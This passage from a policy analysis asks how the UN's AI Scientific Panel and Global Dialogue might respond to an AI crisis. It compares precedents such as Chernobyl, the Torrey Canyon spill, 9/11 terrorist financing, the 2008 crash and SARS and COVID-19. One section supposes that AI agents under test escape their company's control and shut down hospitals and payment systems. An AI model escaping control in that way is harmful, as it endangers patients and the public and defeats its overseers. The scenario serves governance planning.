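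**The Security Council** could do the most in the least time. With nine votes in favour and no veto, it could declare an AI incident a threat to peace and oblige every state to preserve evidence, make its companies cooperate and admit inspectors. It could also appoint its own investigators or tell states to cooperate with the Panel. In a press release on the brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". Such language could help bring an incident before the Council.

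Any permanent member, including the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, could veto all of this. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reported that the two countries took opposing positions on global AI governance at a Council meeting in September 2026. A permanent member can also end an investigation it once accepted. In 2015, the Council created a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017.

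States could sign a treaty giving an international body lasting inspection powers, but it would bind only the states that joined, and treaty negotiations are slow. The UN General Assembly began the process that led to the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2019 and adopted the text in December 2024. The convention takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it. Frightened governments could move faster, and a few could sign an agreement among themselves. But if the countries where the leading AI companies are based didn't join, the inspectors would have little to inspect.

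National governments could bypass all five routes by sharing what they know with the Panel. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Confidentiality rules restrict what that office may pass on, but a government or regulator could agree with the Panel beforehand on what to send and how to protect it. In the first days of a crisis, such an agreement might help the Panel more than a new resolution would.

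### A shock on 15 January 2027

Suppose that on Friday 15 January 2027, a company loses control of AI agents it is testing, and they shut down hospitals and payment systems in a dozen countries. Nobody has evidence that an army is involved.

**Within 24 hours**, the affected governments and the company would handle nearly all of the response. The Security Council could meet that night. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor, two weeks into the job, would have to decide whether to bring the matter to the Council formally, as Article 99 of the Charter allows. The Panel's members could meet by video, and no rule would stop them from publishing a brief the same day, but the brief could contain little more than the company had already made public. The Dialogue's co-chairs could call governments.

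Before the weekend was over, the Council could also legally order every state to cooperate with an investigation. It has acted quickly before. It condemned the attacks of 11 September 2001 the next day, and 17 days after the attacks it required all states to make financing terrorism a crime. The permanent members agreed on both decisions. If the company in this example were American, the order could pass only if the United States accepted an international investigation of one of its own firms.

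**By 15 February**, the Panel could have given the Assembly the first of its two yearly updates. If it worked as fast as it did in 2026, its thematic brief would arrive in the second half of March. The Assembly could also have adopted a short resolution asking for an urgent assessment and calling on states to share evidence. New staff would be harder to get because the Assembly normally settles each year's budget the December before. Until the Fifth Committee took up the question, the Panel would probably depend on donations, borrowed officials and whatever resources the Secretary-General could find.

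Without the Panel, the Assembly would be in a much weaker position at this stage. The Assembly appointed the Panel's first members 140 days after the call for candidates opened on 25 September 2025. If it had instead created a panel on the day of the shock and chosen members at the same pace, it would have appointed them on 4 June 2027, a month after the Dialogue.

**By 3 May**, 108 days after the shock, ministers would arrive in New York for the Dialogue and hear the Panel present its annual report. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticises tying this report to a political calendar that the Panel does not control. In this example the calendar would help, because governments would hear the evidence while they still remembered the accident. The two-day meeting would not itself produce a decision. The first Dialogue's co-chairs released their 18-page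 summary on 8 September 2026, two months after the Geneva meeting, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. If the second pair took as long, their summary would appear in early July. Governments that wanted new powers for the Panel would have to negotiate a separate resolution, perhaps using the Dialogue to find supporters.

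By 15 January 2028, the Assembly would have had a full year to change the Panel's mandate. It would also have passed a budget drawn up since the accident, which could pay for permanent emergency staff. The Panel could plausibly have a duty officer, a right to ask states for incident reports, and a procedure for a group of governments to call an urgent meeting. Legal access to a company's models would still depend on the Council, national law or a treaty that would probably not be in force.

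The Panel and the Dialogue would save the most time between the first week and about the fourth month after a crisis began. On the first day, companies and governments with access to the failed systems would help much more. After a year, governments could have built a new institution if they had agreed on what to build.

### The decisions due in 2027 and 2028

The consultations on common understandings led by Cha and Williams are the next chance to agree on any of this in advance. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) predicts that their result will shape the Dialogue and what follows it. It also quotes the first co-chairs' finding that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

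The phrase "priority areas" is broad enough to allow a modest agreement on emergencies. Governments could name incident reporting as a priority, define a serious incident, or ask the Panel to prepare an urgent assessment whenever a set number of states requested one. These steps would not be binding, but they would supply some of the missing draft text. If the talks aim for consensus, as UN talks of this kind usually do, any of the larger powers could block them.

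According to the Center on International Cooperation, the high-level review will follow in September 2027. But the Assembly's 82nd session lasts until September 2028, so a decision on the Panel and the Dialogue could come months after the main meeting.

Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, the continuation of both bodies' terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon by the General Assembly" during the review. The paragraph does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision.

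On one reading, the mandates would lapse unless renewed, because states would not need to decide on "continuation" if the bodies continued anyway. A government that wanted to close the Panel could argue for this reading and block agreement on a renewal, without having to propose closure.

If the Assembly takes no decision, both mandates would most likely stay in force, and a state that wanted to end them would have to win a vote. The Assembly established the Panel without an end date and decided to hold the Dialogue every year. When UN members want a body to expire, they normally give a date or a period, as the Security Council does with peacekeeping missions. The word "may" permits a decision without requiring one, and it replaced the firmer "shall be reviewed" in the June 2025 draft. The United Nations also describes the Panel as a "standing" mechanism.

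The Panel could still run out of members, because their terms end on 11 February 2029 and the resolution does not clearly provide for replacing them. It asks the Secretary-General to launch "a" call and recommend "a list of 40 members", and does not mention later rounds or reappointment. The Secretary-General could reasonably read this as covering each new three-year term, but the Assembly would still have to appoint the people on the list, and opponents could demand a vote again. If the next selection took 140 days, like the first, the call would have to open by about 24 September 2028, weeks after the 82nd session closes.

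The Dialogue has a similar but smaller gap. The Assembly chose UN events for it to accompany in 2026 and 2027, but not for later years. Under the alternation rule, the 2028 meeting should return to Geneva, but someone still has to choose the event.

The review could remove most of this uncertainty with one sentence asking the Secretary-General to run a new selection every three years. The same resolution could add an emergency procedure. Asking for either would be risky for supporters, because reopening the text would also let other states propose narrower mandates. If they did not ask and the appointments then stalled, the Panel would still exist in law but would have no members to respond to a shock in the spring of 2029.

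## When has a shock made a weak international body stronger?

Governments strengthened existing international bodies after the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill of 1967, the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. Before the shock, each body had mostly given advice in the affected field and could not legally compel anyone. These precedents best fit the hope that states would one day strengthen the Panel and the Dialogue. But the crisis argument also requires that governments acted faster because the body already existed, and powerful states in a hurry sometimes need little help. Because all four bodies gained something, these cases cannot show how often governments respond to a shock this way.

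### Chernobyl and the guidelines in the drawer

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Its inspectors could check, under binding agreements, that countries were not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but it could do little more than advise on safety. According to an article in the IAEA's journal, the agency's safety standards were mandatory only for its own operations and for projects that used its help. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* reports that the agency had long wanted a worldwide system for reporting incidents at nuclear plants but met resistance, apparently because the information was confidential or commercially sensitive.

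The IAEA had more success with advice on emergencies. In 1982, 44 of the 56 countries that answered an IAEA questionnaire indicated that they might not cope alone with a major radiation accident. The agency's Board of Governors, a committee of member states, had the Director General convene experts, and two sets of non-binding guidelines followed. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310, 1984) covered help for a stricken country. Its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321, 1985) covered warning other countries. Both offered wording that states could copy into agreements with one another. The assistance guidelines were also meant to supply terms that a stricken country and its helpers could agree on quickly during an emergency.

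Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union had helped write the notification guidelines but took nearly three days to disclose the accident, as the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported, and Western governments were furious.

Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, flew to Moscow in early May, and his staff proposed two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. The IAEA Board's report *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) gives the dates that followed. On 21 May, 25 days after the Chernobyl explosion, the Board decided to convene government experts. Experts from 62 member states met from 21 July to 15 August. The General Conference adopted both conventions on 26 September, exactly five months after the accident. Fischer calls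 this a speed record for agreements between governments. The notification convention took effect on 27 October and the assistance convention the following February.

The texts of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) and the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) show that earlier experts had already done much of the drafting.

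| Subject | Guidelines, 1984–85 | Conventions, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Which accidents to report | Releases that might cross a border and could matter for radiological safety | Nearly the same test, now a duty |
| Whom to tell | Neighbouring states | Every state that may be physically affected, and the IAEA |
| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day | Available continuously, with one inside the IAEA |
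| Contents of a report | Seven items | Eight items, with the assumed or established cause added |
| Confidentiality | Recipients keep the information confidential | Recipients may use it freely unless the sender gave it in confidence |
| Accidents with no effect abroad | States "may wish" to include them | States "may" report them |
| Joint emergency plans and exercises | A full section of advice | No equivalent duty |
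| Duty to send help | None | None, but a state must answer a request promptly |
| Disputes over assistance | Arbitration if any party asks | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, with an opt-out |

Much of the work was changing "should" to "shall". The clause on ending assistance is nearly identical in both documents. The other changes mostly reflect what had gone wrong in April. The guidelines had assumed an accident near a border, but Chernobyl's fallout spread across Europe, so the drafters extended the duty to notify to cover every country that might be affected. They also gave the IAEA, which had no role in the earlier notification scheme, the job of passing on warnings.

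The ready text also limited the treaty. The guidelines had required reports only of accidents whose radiation might cross a border, and the drafters kept that threshold. The Netherlands wanted governments to report any accident that set off an emergency response outside the plant, and other countries wanted the treaty to cover nuclear weapons. The conference sent these proposals to the Board for later discussion. The five nuclear powers did pledge to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour. A similar voluntary pledge might be one way to work around the Panel's exclusion of military AI.

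The notification duty was therefore binding but narrow. The government of the country where the accident happens still decides whether the release could reach another country. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said that his government had reported late because it did not understand the scale of the accident or realise that contamination would cross the border. A government could give the same reason for a delay under the convention. Blix was right to tell reporters that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation", but he also called the text the common denominator that states could reach that day.

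The IAEA gained no power to inspect reactors for safety without an invitation. Blix said the agency had raised its safety budget from $6 million to $8 million a year and would increase its voluntary plant inspections to about 20 a year by 1988. By Fischer's count, these missions rose from 6 in 1986 to 11 in 1989, then fell to between 5 and 7 a year. In a 1988 article, Peter Cameron called the two conventions a considerable achievement but said they underlined how determined states were to keep control of nuclear matters at home. States did not adopt a treaty with general safety duties for nuclear power plants until 1994, and even that one relied on governments reviewing each other's reports.

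The closest parallel to the Panel is the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, 14 experts with no powers over anyone, which Blix set up at the IAEA in 1985. Soviet officials explained the Chernobyl accident to foreign specialists in Vienna in August 1986, and the group had a report ready in September. It revised the report in 1992, and Fischer describes how the blame, at first placed mostly on the operators, shifted towards the reactor's design. The Soviet participants had been remarkably frank, but a quick expert assessment can still be wrong on important points when most of the evidence comes from the party responsible for the accident.

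The IAEA's record helps separate the effect of the shock from the effect of the institution. In 1974 its staff began studying a convention to protect nuclear material from theft. States adopted one in 1979, but it took effect only in February 1987, after 21 states had ratified it. The process took about thirteen years with an established agency but no comparable shock. Chernobyl made governments willing to act faster, and negotiators helped by letting the new conventions take effect once three states had agreed to be bound.

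The IAEA probably shortened the response to the shock by at least several months. It had a Board that could meet in May, lawyers who had prepared treaties before, and agreed wording that the Soviet Union had helped to write. Western European countries could have written a regional treaty without it. Several had signed bilateral agreements on speedy notification since 1977, as Watanabe notes in *Multilateral conventions*, and could have drawn on those texts. But a regional treaty would have done little about a Soviet accident unless Moscow joined, and both sides already belonged to the IAEA.

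Governments also had a strong commercial motive. According to the IAEA's record of the September conference, one delegate said that Chernobyl had dealt "a near-fatal blow" to nuclear energy and that the industry's future was at stake. Governments with reactors needed to reassure the public, and a modest treaty served that purpose. After an AI accident, governments that host AI companies might want a modest agreement for the same reason.

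### The *Torrey Canyon* and the shipping organisation

The tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall on 18 March 1967 carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil. The oil fouled beaches in England and later in Brittany, and the British government sent aircraft to bomb the wreck to try to burn off the remaining oil. The government did not know how far international law let it act against a foreign ship outside British waters, or who would pay for the damage.

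The obvious place to raise these questions was the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), a UN agency in London. States signed its founding convention in 1948, but it took ten years for enough of them to ratify it. The convention described IMCO's functions as "consultative and advisory". IMCO could prepare treaties for states to sign, and it administered a 1954 treaty that restricted the discharge of oil at sea. But most of its work was technical and concerned ship safety, and it had no permanent body for legal questions.

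Britain pressed for action, and the IMCO Council held a special session in early May, about seven weeks after the wreck. The Council drew up a programme of technical and legal studies, and the organisation created a Legal Committee, which still exists, to handle the legal ones. Within a few months, IMCO had taken on a new field of work without amending its founding convention.

The treaties took much longer. States adopted two conventions in Brussels in November 1969, two years and eight months after the spill. One lets a coastal state act on the high seas against a damaged ship that threatens it with serious oil pollution. The other makes a tanker's owner liable for pollution damage without proof of fault, up to a limit, and requires owners to insure tankers carrying larger oil cargoes. Both took effect in 1975. A third treaty, adopted in 1971, set up a fund to compensate for damage beyond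 the owner's limit.

These results were stronger than the nuclear conventions because they gave coastal states a legal right to intervene and victims a claim against the shipowner. But the new duties fell on shipowners and states. IMCO still could not board a ship or fine an owner, and it depended on governments to enforce what they had signed.

When the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in 1967, the organisation already existed but had no draft treaty on liability or intervention. This probably explains much of why it took 32 months to agree treaties, compared with five months after Chernobyl. The Comité Maritime International, a private association of maritime lawyers, prepared a liability draft that was used in the talks. In January 1969, before governments had agreed a treaty, seven oil companies set up a voluntary scheme to pay for clean-up costs, partly because they hoped to influence what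 governments would demand.

States could also have managed without IMCO. Maritime lawyers and the Belgian government had been producing conventions at diplomatic conferences in Brussels since before the First World War. Fischer mentions one in 1962 that adopted a convention on liability for nuclear ships. Britain and France could have taken oil pollution to a Brussels conference and might have had a result about as soon. IMCO does not seem to have made the process much faster.

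It did keep the subject under discussion after public anger faded. In 1973 IMCO held a conference that adopted MARPOL, a much wider treaty against pollution from ships. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified it. A run of tanker accidents in the winter of 1976–77, several of them in or near American waters, led the United States to demand stricter rules, and another IMCO conference revised the treaty in February 1978. The treaty took effect in October 1983, more than sixteen years after the *Torrey Canyon* spill. By then IMCO had been renamed the International Maritime Organization.

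This case suggests that the Panel and the Dialogue could gain a great deal from a shock, though perhaps not quickly. IMCO needed a second set of accidents to finish what the first had begun. It could make use of them without starting again because it still had staff, a committee and an unratified treaty.

### Terrorist money and a task force with no treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) moved much faster than either agency. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created it at its Paris summit in July 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money. It had no treaty and only a small secretariat, housed at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In 2001 its 31 members were 29 countries or territories and two regional organisations.

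The FATF's main product was a set of 40 recommendations on matters such as how banks should check their customers and report suspicious payments. No one was legally bound to follow them. But members sent teams to assess each other's laws, and from 2000 the FATF published a list of countries and territories that it considered uncooperative, which made banks wary of doing business in those places. So although the FATF was legally weak, it already had a way to put pressure on governments, which neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has.

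After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush signed an order on 23 September to freeze the assets of people and groups linked to terrorism. The Security Council adopted a binding resolution on terrorist financing on 28 September. On 6 October the G7 finance ministers asked the FATF to hold a special meeting and take on terrorist financing. The FATF met in Washington on 29 and 30 October and adopted eight special recommendations, 49 days after the attacks.

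In its recommendations, the FATF told governments to criminalise terrorist financing, freeze terrorist assets, require banks to report suspected cases, and tighten rules on wire transfers, informal money transfer systems and charities. Members agreed to assess themselves by the end of 2001 and to comply by June 2002. After that, the FATF would begin to identify countries that lacked adequate measures. Its existing peer reviews and the threat of listing gave the new rules some force from the start. In 2005 the Security Council strongly urged all states to implement the FATF's standards, though many of them had never had a say in those standards.

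The UN General Assembly adopted a treaty against the financing of terrorism in December 1999, but only four states had ratified it by September 11, 2001. After the attacks, FATF's first recommendation on terrorist financing was to ratify that treaty. The treaty became very useful within weeks, which is perhaps the best argument for writing down rules on AI incidents now, even if few governments sign them.

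The response was fast mainly because the United States had the motive and the power to act. Its control over access to the dollar gave foreign banks a reason to obey even without a multilateral body. The Security Council resolution had already created the broad obligation, which would have existed without the FATF. The FATF added detailed rules and a way to check compliance. Its early history gives a rough idea of how much time was saved by using an existing body. After its creation in 1989, the FATF took the better part of a year to issue its first recommendations and longer to build its peer reviews. In 2001 it extended both to terrorist financing in seven weeks.

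Writing the rules in haste caused problems. The recommendation on charities, which frightened governments wrote in a few weeks, described non-profit organisations as particularly vulnerable to terrorist abuse. Civil society groups complained for years that governments used it as an excuse to restrict them. The FATF dropped that description in 2016, fifteen years later.

The Panel would find this example hard to copy. The FATF's members were 29 mostly like-minded governments, whose officials could agree to change its work at a single two-day meeting. A wider mandate for the Panel would need a General Assembly resolution, which governments might argue over for months. Excluding most of the world made the FATF quicker but its standards less legitimate, and developing countries pressed for the UN's AI bodies partly because they had been left out of similar groups.

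### The Financial Stability Forum and its new name

The G7 also created the Financial Stability Forum, in response to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. From April 1999 it brought together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international organisations to discuss risks to the financial system. It had a small secretariat in Basel and no power over its members. Most large developing economies, including China, India and Brazil, did not belong.

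Financial markets were already in trouble when the Financial Stability Forum gave the G7 a report with 67 recommendations in April 2008. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September. Leaders of the G20, which includes the large developing economies, met in Washington on 15 November and called on the Forum to widen its membership. In March 2009 the Forum invited the G20 countries that were not yet members to join. At their London summit on 2 April, 199 days after Lehman's collapse, the G20 leaders replaced the Forum with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which had a broader mandate.

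The new Board was to monitor weaknesses in the financial system, coordinate the work of the bodies that set financial standards, and run early warning exercises with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its members committed to implementing international standards and undergoing peer reviews. But its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, it works by consensus, and it cannot punish a member that ignores its advice.

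Eric Helleiner's *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014) argues that replacing the Financial Stability Forum with the Financial Stability Board in 2009 was a modest change. The American treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, had presented the Board as a fourth pillar of the world economic order beside the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. Helleiner finds the comparison overblown, since the Board had few staff, no treaty and no real means of enforcement, and the major governments did not want to give up control of their own banks. He concludes that the 2008 financial crisis changed global financial governance much less than leaders claimed at the time.

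Daniel Drezner's *The System Worked* (2014) judges the response more favorably, arguing that international economic institutions did well enough to prevent a second Great Depression. Both views can be right, because a body can be useful without having gained much power. In 2011 the Board published a list of 29 banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and regulators required such banks to hold more capital. The Board relied on national regulators choosing to cooperate, and large developing countries had more reason to cooperate once they had seats.

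Helleiner's criticism matters for the Panel because governments could respond to an AI shock in the same way, by giving it more members, a wider mandate and a better name but no right to see companies' internal information. That would seem to support the argument that crises strengthen weak institutions, yet it might add little to what the Panel could already do.

The evidence that having an existing body speeds up reform is weak here too. In October 1998 the G7 asked Hans Tietmeyer, the head of Germany's central bank, to propose a new structure, and the Forum first met about six months later, in April 1999. Turning it into the Board took about six and a half months. That was a larger task, because it meant agreeing on new members and a new mandate during a worldwide recession, but the comparison gives no sign that having the Forum made the political decision faster. The timing depended largely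 on the dates of the two G20 summits.

The Forum also did little of the emergency work. Central banks lent money to each other and to failing markets, and governments rescued their own banks. Within weeks of Lehman's collapse, the United States called the G20 leaders to their first meeting. The leaders could rely on contacts between their finance ministers, who had met regularly since 1999.

The Forum did save time once the leaders had decided. It published principles for limiting pay that encouraged bankers to take risks on the day of the London summit, because its working groups had already been drafting them. The Board added detailed standards by September. A new body would have spent those months hiring staff and choosing a chair.

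## When have governments gone around the existing body after a shock?

After the invasion of South Korea in 1950, the oil embargo of 1973 and the financial crisis of 2008, governments bypassed an existing organisation with a relevant mandate and responded through another one. In 1950 and 1973, the bypassed organisation had more legal power on paper than the Panel or the Dialogue has. The WHO is a mixed case. Governments gave it new powers after the SARS epidemic of 2002–03 but very few after COVID-19, which killed thousands of times as many people. Any estimate of *q*, the chance that governments would strengthen the UN's AI bodies after a shock, has to count these cases as well as those in which governments strengthened the existing body.

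### The oil embargo and a new agency inside an old one

The OECD looked well placed to handle an oil shortage in 1973. Its Council of all 24 member governments could take binding decisions, and energy fell within its remit. It also had an emergency plan for its European members, as Scott, a former chief lawyer of the International Energy Agency (IEA), explains in the agency's official history. In a shortage, 90% of the oil left after supplying ships and aircraft would go to countries in proportion to their normal consumption, and a committee would allot the rest to hardship cases. A standby group of 15 oil companies would advise. But the plan could start only if the Council agreed unanimously.

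In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab producers began to cut their output from about 20.8 million barrels a day to about 15.8 million. They also embargoed the United States, the Netherlands and four other countries. By January the reference price of a barrel had risen from $2.59 to $11.65.

Nobody formally proposed using the OECD plan. Ulf Lantzke, the IEA's first director, later explained that governments trusted the oil market to adjust, that some worried about offending the exporters, and, most important in his view, that governments lacked information. The OECD's oil committee met four times, the 15 companies never met as a group, and each government looked after itself. Officials had begun talks that summer on extending the plan to the United States and Canada, but the crisis came before they finished.

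Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, proposed a new energy group in London on 12 December 1973. Thirteen oil-consuming countries met in Washington in February 1974, and all of them except France supported a follow-up group, which negotiated in Brussels from March to November. On 18 November, 13 months after the embargo began, 16 countries signed the IEA's founding treaty.

The founders had considered both a separate organisation and an ordinary part of the OECD. They rejected the second because any OECD member, including those that did not want to join the agency, could then have blocked its decisions. They settled on an autonomous agency housed at the OECD. The OECD Council had to approve this, and France could have vetoed it but abstained.

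The treaty tried to remove the weaknesses that had left the OECD plan unused. When supplies fall by a set amount, the agency's secretariat, rather than a meeting of governments, makes the finding that triggers oil sharing, although governments can still intervene afterwards. Under the rules, most decisions need only a majority, with votes weighted partly by oil consumption, but in practice members have nearly always decided by consensus.

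The OECD still saved the founders time. It supplied offices, legal status, statistics and experienced staff, and the signatories agreed to apply the treaty provisionally, so the IEA could start work on the day they signed. This suggests that the Panel could be useful in a crisis without gaining any power. A group of governments alarmed by an AI accident could set up their own inspectorate, with their own voting rules, and use the Panel's experts and reports to get it started.

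Better institutions might not have prevented much of the damage from the 1973 oil shock. According to the second volume of the IEA's *The History of the International Energy Agency*, industrial countries were vulnerable perhaps less because of weak organisations than because of years of optimistic, passive oil policy. A standing body can speed up a response, but treaties offer few quick remedies to governments that have let their dependence on something grow for a decade.

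### The financial crisis at the G20 and at the United Nations

In 2008 the UN could debate the world economy and make recommendations through the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council, but it had no money to lend. The IMF and the World Bank are formally part of the UN system, but they have their own treaties and boards, and the General Assembly cannot give them orders. The countries that contribute most hold the most votes on those boards.

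After Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon offered to host an emergency summit at UN headquarters. President George W. Bush instead invited the G20 leaders to Washington in November. At their London summit in April 2009, the leaders created the Financial Stability Board and announced a $1.1 trillion package, which included tripling the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion. By September they were calling the G20 the main forum for their economic cooperation.

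The UN held its own conference on the crisis on 24–26 June 2009, more than nine months after the collapse and after two G20 summits. Disputes over the draft outcome had delayed it by three weeks, and the leaders of the largest economies stayed away. The Assembly's president, Miguel d'Escoto Brockmann of Nicaragua, had appointed a commission of experts under the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The commission's proposals included an international panel of experts to monitor risks to the world economy, modelled on the UN's climate panel. The conference only asked the Economic and Social Council to consider something similar, and governments do not appear to have set it up. The American delegate said at the close that the UN had neither the expertise nor the mandate to discuss reform of the IMF and the financial system.

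Governments bypassed the General Assembly mainly because a few of them had the money. The G20's members produced most of the world's output and could commit funds in a room of about 30 people. The Assembly had 192 members, many of them victims of a crisis they had not caused and could not pay to end. Excluding them was unfair, but it made the response faster. After an AI accident, the governments that host the leading companies would have a similar advantage, because they could order those companies to hand over records while the Assembly was still discussing a draft.

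This case is less discouraging for the Panel than it first appears. Before leaders promoted it in 2008, the G20 was already a standing body, though a weak one, for finance ministers and central bankers. The UN was proposing an expert panel in the middle of the crisis, when governments had little patience for one. The AI Panel already exists, so nobody would have to persuade governments to create it during a crisis.

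### The Military Staff Committee, a strong body on paper

The founders of the United Nations intended the Security Council to have armed forces available to it. Under Article 43 of the Charter, member states promised to supply troops and facilities through special agreements, which the Council would negotiate "as soon as possible". The Military Staff Committee, consisting of the military chiefs of the five permanent members or their representatives, would advise on using them. The Charter also gave the Committee a part in deciding how ready national air force units should be for urgent action. No other body in these cases began with such ambitious plans.

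According to *Article 43*, the UN's official account of how states have applied that provision, the Council told the committee in February 1946 to study the provision from a military point of view. A year later the Council asked for basic principles by 30 April 1947, and the committee delivered them on that date. In June the Council provisionally approved the articles on which the five delegations agreed, then stopped at Article 11 of the draft, on how much each permanent member should contribute.

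China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted contributions of comparable overall size, but thought the mix of land, sea and air forces could vary by country. The Soviet Union wanted contributions equal in both size and composition. It also wanted the forces to go home within 30 to 90 days of completing a task, while the other four said only "as soon as possible". The Council last discussed the report on 15 July 1947, and a year later the committee admitted that it was deadlocked. The Council never concluded an agreement under Article 43.

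North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. With the Soviet Union boycotting its meetings, the Security Council recommended within days that states help South Korea, and on 7 July it asked them to put their forces under American command. The Military Staff Committee had no part in running the war. That November, the resolution in which the General Assembly created emergency special sessions also urged the Council to make Article 43 and the committee work. The Council did not take up the recommendation.

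The Security Council had another opportunity to use the Military Staff Committee in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait and as the Cold War was ending. It invited states enforcing the naval blockade to coordinate through the committee where appropriate, but the United States and its allies kept command of the war. Critics cited by Global Policy Forum complain that the UN has damaged its credibility by subcontracting force to NATO, West African states and ad hoc coalitions. The committee still meets.

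Small membership did not help here, because each of the five could block the others and two of them were becoming enemies. If the Assembly responded to an AI shock by giving the Panel a right to inspect laboratories "under arrangements to be agreed", it might repeat the mistake of Article 43. Governments would have granted the power but put off the disputed part until they had less reason to settle it.

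### The World Health Organization after SARS

Before 2003 the WHO could do little about an epidemic that a government wanted to hide. Its International Health Regulations of 1969 were legally binding, but by 2003 they required countries to report only three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. The secretariat could publish information about an outbreak only if the country concerned approved. In 1995 member states asked for the regulations to be revised, and the talks dragged on for years.

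SARS, a new and severe pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002. It infected 8,096 people in 32 countries and territories and killed 774. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) describes how the WHO secretariat under Gro Harlem Brundtland publicly criticised governments that withheld information, including China's. In April 2003 it advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and later extended such advice to ten areas in total, including some in Canada. No government had authorised the secretariat to do this, and China objected fiercely.

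The SARS outbreak was over within months. In May 2005 the WHO's member states adopted the revised International Health Regulations, ten years after they had asked for them and a little over two years after the WHO's first global alert on SARS. Governments must now report any event that may be an international emergency, whatever the disease, within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO may also act on information from sources other than governments. Its Director-General can declare an emergency after consulting a committee of experts, and can recommend measures, though states do not have to follow them.

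Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the result largely to precedent. The secretariat could point to an epidemic it had helped stop by using the powers under discussion, and states, some grudgingly, then made those powers legal. The WHO's boldness also hurt only a few places, mainly in China and Canada, while every other government benefited.

SARS is the most encouraging case for anyone who thinks the Panel could grow stronger through use. A text was ready when the shock came, and an advisory body acted beyond its instructions. But by then the WHO had been at work for 55 years and had thousands of staff and routine contact with health ministries. If the Panel publicly accused a government of hiding an AI accident, it would have no comparable record to protect it, and its members' next appointment would depend on a General Assembly vote.

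Success in one emergency did not earn the WHO lasting trust. After it declared swine flu a pandemic in 2009, critics accused it of overreacting, and member states placed some restrictions on its authority. It responded too slowly to the 2014 Ebola epidemic and lost trust again.

### COVID-19 and the unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Despite the powers it gained in 2005, it could not send investigators into China without an invitation, and many governments closed their borders against its advice. The United States accused it of favouring China, cut its funding and gave notice that it would leave. President Joe Biden reversed that decision in 2021, but President Donald Trump ordered a withdrawal again in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

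WHO member states agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a new treaty. In 2024 they adopted amendments to the health regulations that added a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency". They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the WHO declared Covid-19 an emergency. Neither the amendments nor the agreement gives the WHO a right to enter a country or punish one. The agreement states that it gives the WHO secretariat no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

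The agreement is not in force. States left its hardest subject, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return companies using the system would set aside part of their vaccines, treatments and tests for the WHO to distribute. States cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is adopted, according to the WHO statement reposted in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and asked for up to another year.

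The seventh round of talks, in July, also ended without consensus, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developed countries favoured anonymous access to the genetic sequences. Developing countries would then be sharing data without being able to trace who used it, so they would have no guarantee of receiving the products.

In September, delegates were still discussing which pathogens the annex covers, which laboratories and databases belong to the system, and whom its advisory group should report to. Several delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries in the talks. After another round in November, governments repeated that they aimed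 to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even if they do, at least 60 states must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

The size of a shock did not determine what the WHO gained. SARS killed fewer than 800 people and helped produce a broad new reporting duty, while COVID-19 killed millions and led to an agreement that was still incomplete nearly seven years later. In 2003 the secretariat had a half-finished revision and a success to point to, whereas in 2020 it had no draft treaty, its most important funder had turned against it, and governments were competing for vaccines. A severe AI accident might likewise leave governments blaming each other and competing for whatever had become scarce, which could make agreement harder than it would be after a smaller accident.

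### What the systematic studies found

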